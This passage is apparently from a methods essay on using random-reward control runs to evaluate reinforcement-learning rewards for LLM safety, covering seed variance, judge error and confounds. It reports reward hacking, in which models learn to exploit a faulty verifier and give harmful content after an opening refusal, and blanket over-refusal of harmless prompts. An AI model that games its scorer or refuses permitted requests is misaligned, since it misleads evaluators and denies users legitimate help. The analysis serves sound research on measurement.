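$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{4^2}{5}+\frac{1^2}{5}} \approx 1.84, \qquad \nu = \frac{(3.2+0.2)^2}{3.2^2/4+0.2^2/4} \approx 4.5$$

With so few degrees of freedom, the 95% interval extends 2.66 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 1 to 11 points. The real reward probably beats the random reward, but the margin could be tiny or almost as large as the full 12-point gain. The control's gain of 6 points is just as uncertain. Even if the other two scores were exact, the control's share of the 12 points could be from about 8% to 92%.

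Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the random-reward runs. Five more of them, with the same average and spread, would narrow the interval to about 3 to 9 points, whereas five more runs with the real reward would barely change it.

Reporting only the best run of each kind would hide most of the difference, because it favours whichever reward gives more variable results. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The best control run would then score about 94.7% and the best real run about 97.2%, so the gap would shrink from 6 points to 2.5.

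Means and standard deviations can also hide the fact that runs fall into two groups. Three runs at 87% and two at 94.5% have almost the same mean and standard deviation as five runs spread evenly between 85% and 95%. With so few runs, researchers can list every score, which would reveal cases like the OLMo-2 checkpoint where Mao and colleagues found that four of eight runs produced most of the average gain.

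### Do equal gains show that the reward taught nothing?

This inference assumes that the runs' final scores really were equal, that equal scores mean equal changes in the model, and that the test would have detected anything the reward taught.

Failing to find a difference is not enough to establish the first premise. If both averages in the invented example had been 96%, with the same spreads, the interval for the difference would still have run from about −5 to +5 points. To show that two rewards are equivalent, researchers should decide in advance how large a difference they would ignore, then check that the interval contains only differences smaller than that.

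The second premise fails when the runs reach the same score in different ways. One model might have learned to recognise jailbreaks while the other refuses almost everything. In Shao and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the use of code kept rising under random rewards but later fell under correct ones, so those runs would have produced different models even if they had ended with equal accuracy.

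The third premise fails if both runs are close to the maximum score. It can also fail if neither run improves because the real reward is too hard to earn. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* describes a case like this, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on a single competition problem. Its success rate rose from 3.9% to only 10.2% when the reward required the correct final answer, but to 92.2% when correct intermediate steps also earned credit. Comparing the first run with a random-reward control might have shown little difference, even though the model could learn the solution.

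If training with random rewards produces the same score as training with the real reward, then the real reward was unnecessary for that score, which may be all a developer wants to know. It doesn't follow that the real reward had no effect, because the two runs could have reached the same score in different ways.

### Does a flat control prove the theory behind a reward?

Shen and colleagues designed their confidence reward around a theory that safety-trained models already "know" when to refuse. If their control was well matched and run with enough seeds, its lack of improvement would show that the reward's content caused the gain. To prove the theory, they would also need to show that confidence was the part of the content that mattered, because the reward may have worked by favoring shorter responses.

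The best argument for the theory is that it also correctly predicted that rewarding uncertainty would make the models less safe. But a theory based on length would predict the same result if uncertain answers tend to be longer. To support one theory over the other, an experiment must test a case where their predictions differ, such as short answers that the model is unsure of.

A reward may teach a model to exploit the scorer's mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes models trained with GRPO against a faulty verifier. The share of test answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five seeds showed the same pattern. If a random-reward control had shown no rise in acceptance, researchers could rightly have attributed the rise to the reward's content, even though the models had learned to exploit the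 verifier's errors. Researchers should therefore evaluate the final models with a scorer that played no part in the reward.

### Is one model family or one seed enough?

Results from a single model can disprove a universal claim, as those from Qwen2.5-Math-7B did for the claim that random rewards cannot raise a benchmark score. They do not establish that other models will respond the same way, and the OLMo and Llama results in mathematics were often very different. In safety experiments, a second model family should also differ in its earlier safety training, because a model that almost always refuses has little room to become safer under any reward.

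A conclusion drawn from a single seed assumes that another seed would have given a similar result. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two seeds under a reward that referred uncertain cases to a second judge. Attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time before training, and afterwards 6.0% of the time with one seed and 23.7% with the other. A single run could therefore have suggested either a large improvement or almost none. Two runs are enough to show that results vary between seeds, but too few to estimate the mean precisely. A 95% interval for the mean of two runs extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction, compared with 2.8 for five runs. For these two results, the interval would be wider than the full range from 0% to 100%.

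Using a single seed avoids the expense of more training runs, and the best argument for it is that other evidence can sometimes put a bound on how much the result could vary. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts this argument for measurements such as processing speed, where repeated batches within a run show the variation. It rejects the argument for a 2-point accuracy gain, because differences between seeds can be larger than that.

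Training runs that differ only in seed can agree on one measure and vary widely on another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The model reasoned in the same language each time, and the length of its reasoning hardly varied. But its performance varied more between seeds than in response to any change to the data or training recipe. Random-reward runs could likewise produce similar response lengths across seeds but very different refusal rates.

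Many studies do not report variation between training runs. *SoK* (2026) reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity and found that 38 did not discuss multiple training runs or variance.

Testing one trained model repeatedly addresses a separate source of noise, the variation between evaluations. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine models 20 times each without further training. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on competition tests of 30 or 40 questions. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on such tests. One model's score also varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters, so the real run and the control should be evaluated on the same hardware and software. Repeated evaluations of one model do not show how a second training run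 would have turned out.

### Is the control's gain the share due to training?

In the invented example, we can attribute 6 points of the real run's gain to training and the other 6 to the reward's content only if the training procedure has the same effect in both runs and the two effects add up.

*Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects* (Lund, Vase and colleagues, 2014) tested this kind of assumption in medicine. The researchers gave 48 volunteers painful injections of salt water in the jaw muscle, with or without the painkiller lidocaine. Sometimes they told the volunteers that the injection contained a painkiller, whether or not it did. This let them measure the effect of the drug alone, of expecting it, and of both together.

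On a scale combining the intensity and duration of pain, hidden lidocaine reduced pain by about 4,650 units and the placebo effect reduced it by about 1,630. Together they reduced it by 5,460, less than the sum of 6,280. Subtracting the placebo effect from the combined effect, as an ordinary trial does, would have underestimated the drug's effect by about 18%. The evidence is not strong, because the result was barely statistically significant (P = 0.049), but the shortfall from the sum was larger in volunteers who had larger placebo effects.

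Reinforcement learning has no equivalent of the hidden injection, because a reward can affect a model only through training updates. But researchers can check whether the two runs block the same attacks. Suppose 16 of 100 attacks succeed before training, and the control blocks 6 of these while the real run blocks 12. The real run might block all 6 that the control blocks, or as few as 2 of them. If the overlap is small, describing the control's gain as part of the real run's gain would make no sense. Even complete overlap would not prove that both runs blocked the attacks for the same reason.

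Subtracting the random-reward average from the real-reward average still gives a valid estimate of how much better the real reward is than noise under the same settings. This doesn't require assuming that the effects of the reward and the procedure add up. The control's gain measures what the procedure does when the rewards are random. Neither figure measures what the procedure contributed in the real run, where the reward changed the direction of the updates and the responses the model practised.

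### How noise can look protective

Random updates can damage a model, and some safety tests score that damage as an improvement. Shen and colleagues told their language-model judges to rate an irrelevant response the same as a refusal, so a model that answered every harmful request with nonsense would have a perfect defence success rate.

Incoherent answers can also distort a score in the other direction, making a model look dangerous when it has lost the ability to answer. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions and then gave them harmful requests. Some of the models often answered with a single letter or word, and an automatic judge rated many of these answers unsafe.

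One remedy is to report how many answers are coherent, along with the safety score. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers made a model misbehave by altering its internal activations. Stronger alterations produced more harmful answers until the text broke down. The rate of coherent harmful answers then fell. This could have looked like a recovery if the researchers had not also measured coherence.

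Blanket refusal is harder to detect, because the answers are fluent and safe. In one of Lee and colleagues' two runs with the second judge, attack success fell to 6.0%, but the model also refused 74.3% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, up from 17.9% before training. On the easier harmless prompts in XSTest, the refusal rate rose only from 8.4% to 10.0%, so that test alone would have missed most of the problem. A random-reward control needs the harder test too, since random updates could make the model give a stock refusal more often.

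When models already score near the maximum on a test, it leaves too little room to show differences between rewards. Llama-3.2-3B had a defence success rate of 95.6% before Shen and colleagues trained it, so no reward could have raised it by more than 4.4 points. Stronger attacks can leave more room. The researchers also tested their models with a random search that adapts its attack to each model. The two Qwen models trained for confidence defended against only 71–89% of these attacks, compared with averages of 98.7% and 99.9% on the ready-made ones.

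Automatic judges can also respond to style. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that apologetic wording alone could shift by up to 98% a judge's preference about which of two sources was safer. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. If random updates make a model more apologetic, its safety score could rise even though its answers contain as much harmful information as before.

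Lee and colleagues used an open safety classifier as the reward. In one run, the share of responses that the classifier confidently passed but one of their two reference judges labelled harmful rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then gave the requested content. The other reference judge labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe. A scorer that looks for an opening refusal would also have missed these responses.

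A simple formula shows when a judge's errors matter most. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful responses, $f$ the judge's false-alarm rate, and $J$ the share of harmful responses it catches minus $f$. The measured rate is then

$$m = f + J\,h$$

If the judge has the same error rates in both runs, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $J$, the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate, so a weak judge makes a real effect look smaller. If its error rates differ between runs, the measured rates can differ even when the true rates are equal. For example, suppose 10% of responses are harmful in both runs and the judge never flags a harmless one. If it flags 90% of the harmful responses in one run but only 50% in the other, the measured rates are 9% and 5%.

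*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that an automatic judge is likely to treat the real run and the control differently. The paper uses human labels for 6,642 responses to harmful requests, all of which one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. Across different attacks and models, four other judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. This selection leaves out most obvious refusals, so it understates how accurate the judges would be on ordinary test results. But their accuracy also depended on which model had written the response. On undisguised requests, one judge was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Training can also change a model's style, and so may change how accurately a judge scores its responses.

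Agreement between judges does not solve this problem. Shen and colleagues report correlations above 0.85 between their judges' ratings, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges could be nearly unanimous about some kinds of request and still consistently disagree with people. A better check is for people to label random samples from both runs, including responses the judges rated safe, without knowing which run each response came from. Two people should label each response, because human judgement is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of only 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

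### Choosing further controls

If the random-reward control produces no improvement, the most useful control to add is usually a rival reward, which keeps a feature the researchers suspect might explain the gains but removes the one their theory relies on. For the confidence reward, the rival could be a reward for short answers. If it produced the same improvement, confidence would not be needed to explain the gains. If it didn't, that would rule out brevity as the explanation but leave other alternatives open. Shen and colleagues' low-perplexity reward is less informative as a rival because it also measures a form of confidence.

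When a method beats noise, comparing it with a rival method can also show whether it is worth using. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, the proposed defence did better than random directions, scoring 85.2% and 82.2% under attack, but freezing the model's judge scored higher, at 87.7% and 84.8%. The proposed defence preserved more of the improvement when there was no attack.

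An inverted reward tests whether the effect changes direction with the reward. This is useful when a control's results are noisy, because the results of the real and inverted rewards should differ more from each other than either does from those of a random reward. However, an inverted reward may lower safety by damaging the model generally, and the one Shen and colleagues used also lowered mathematics scores. Researchers should check general ability before concluding that the inverted reward taught the model the opposite behavior.

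If a proposed method adds a new term to an existing reward, the most relevant control is continued training with the old reward, as in *CARE-Drive*. A random-reward run would also remove the old reward's content.

For other results, researchers should change the experiment rather than try another reward. When the control gives the same result as the real run, they should try harder attacks and compare both models with the untrained model under better prompts. The dispute over MATH-500 showed that a poor prompt can make training seem more effective than it was. When the control produces only part of the real run's effect, they should match the two runs more closely, for instance by permuting the real rewards within each group. If the seeds give conflicting results, running more seeds will usually help more than trying another kind of reward.

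### When a random control is not worth its cost

A control run needs almost as much computing as a real run. Using random rewards saves the cost of calling a judge, but Lee and colleagues spent only $1.60 to $2.20 per run on the judge for their main reward.

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. If scores have a standard deviation of $s$ in both groups, the number of runs per group that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ is about

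$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{d^2}$$

With $s = 4$, the formula gives about 7 runs per group for a 6-point difference and 63 for a 2-point difference. It slightly underestimates the number needed when groups are small. One or two control runs are therefore unlikely to settle a dispute about a 2-point difference. A team limited to that many may learn more by auditing the scorer or running more seeds with the real reward.

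Some questions can be answered without a random-reward control. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it is safe and useful, whatever caused the improvement. A researcher comparing two real rewards can train a model with each under the same procedure and compare the results. A random-reward control would add only whether each reward works better than noise.
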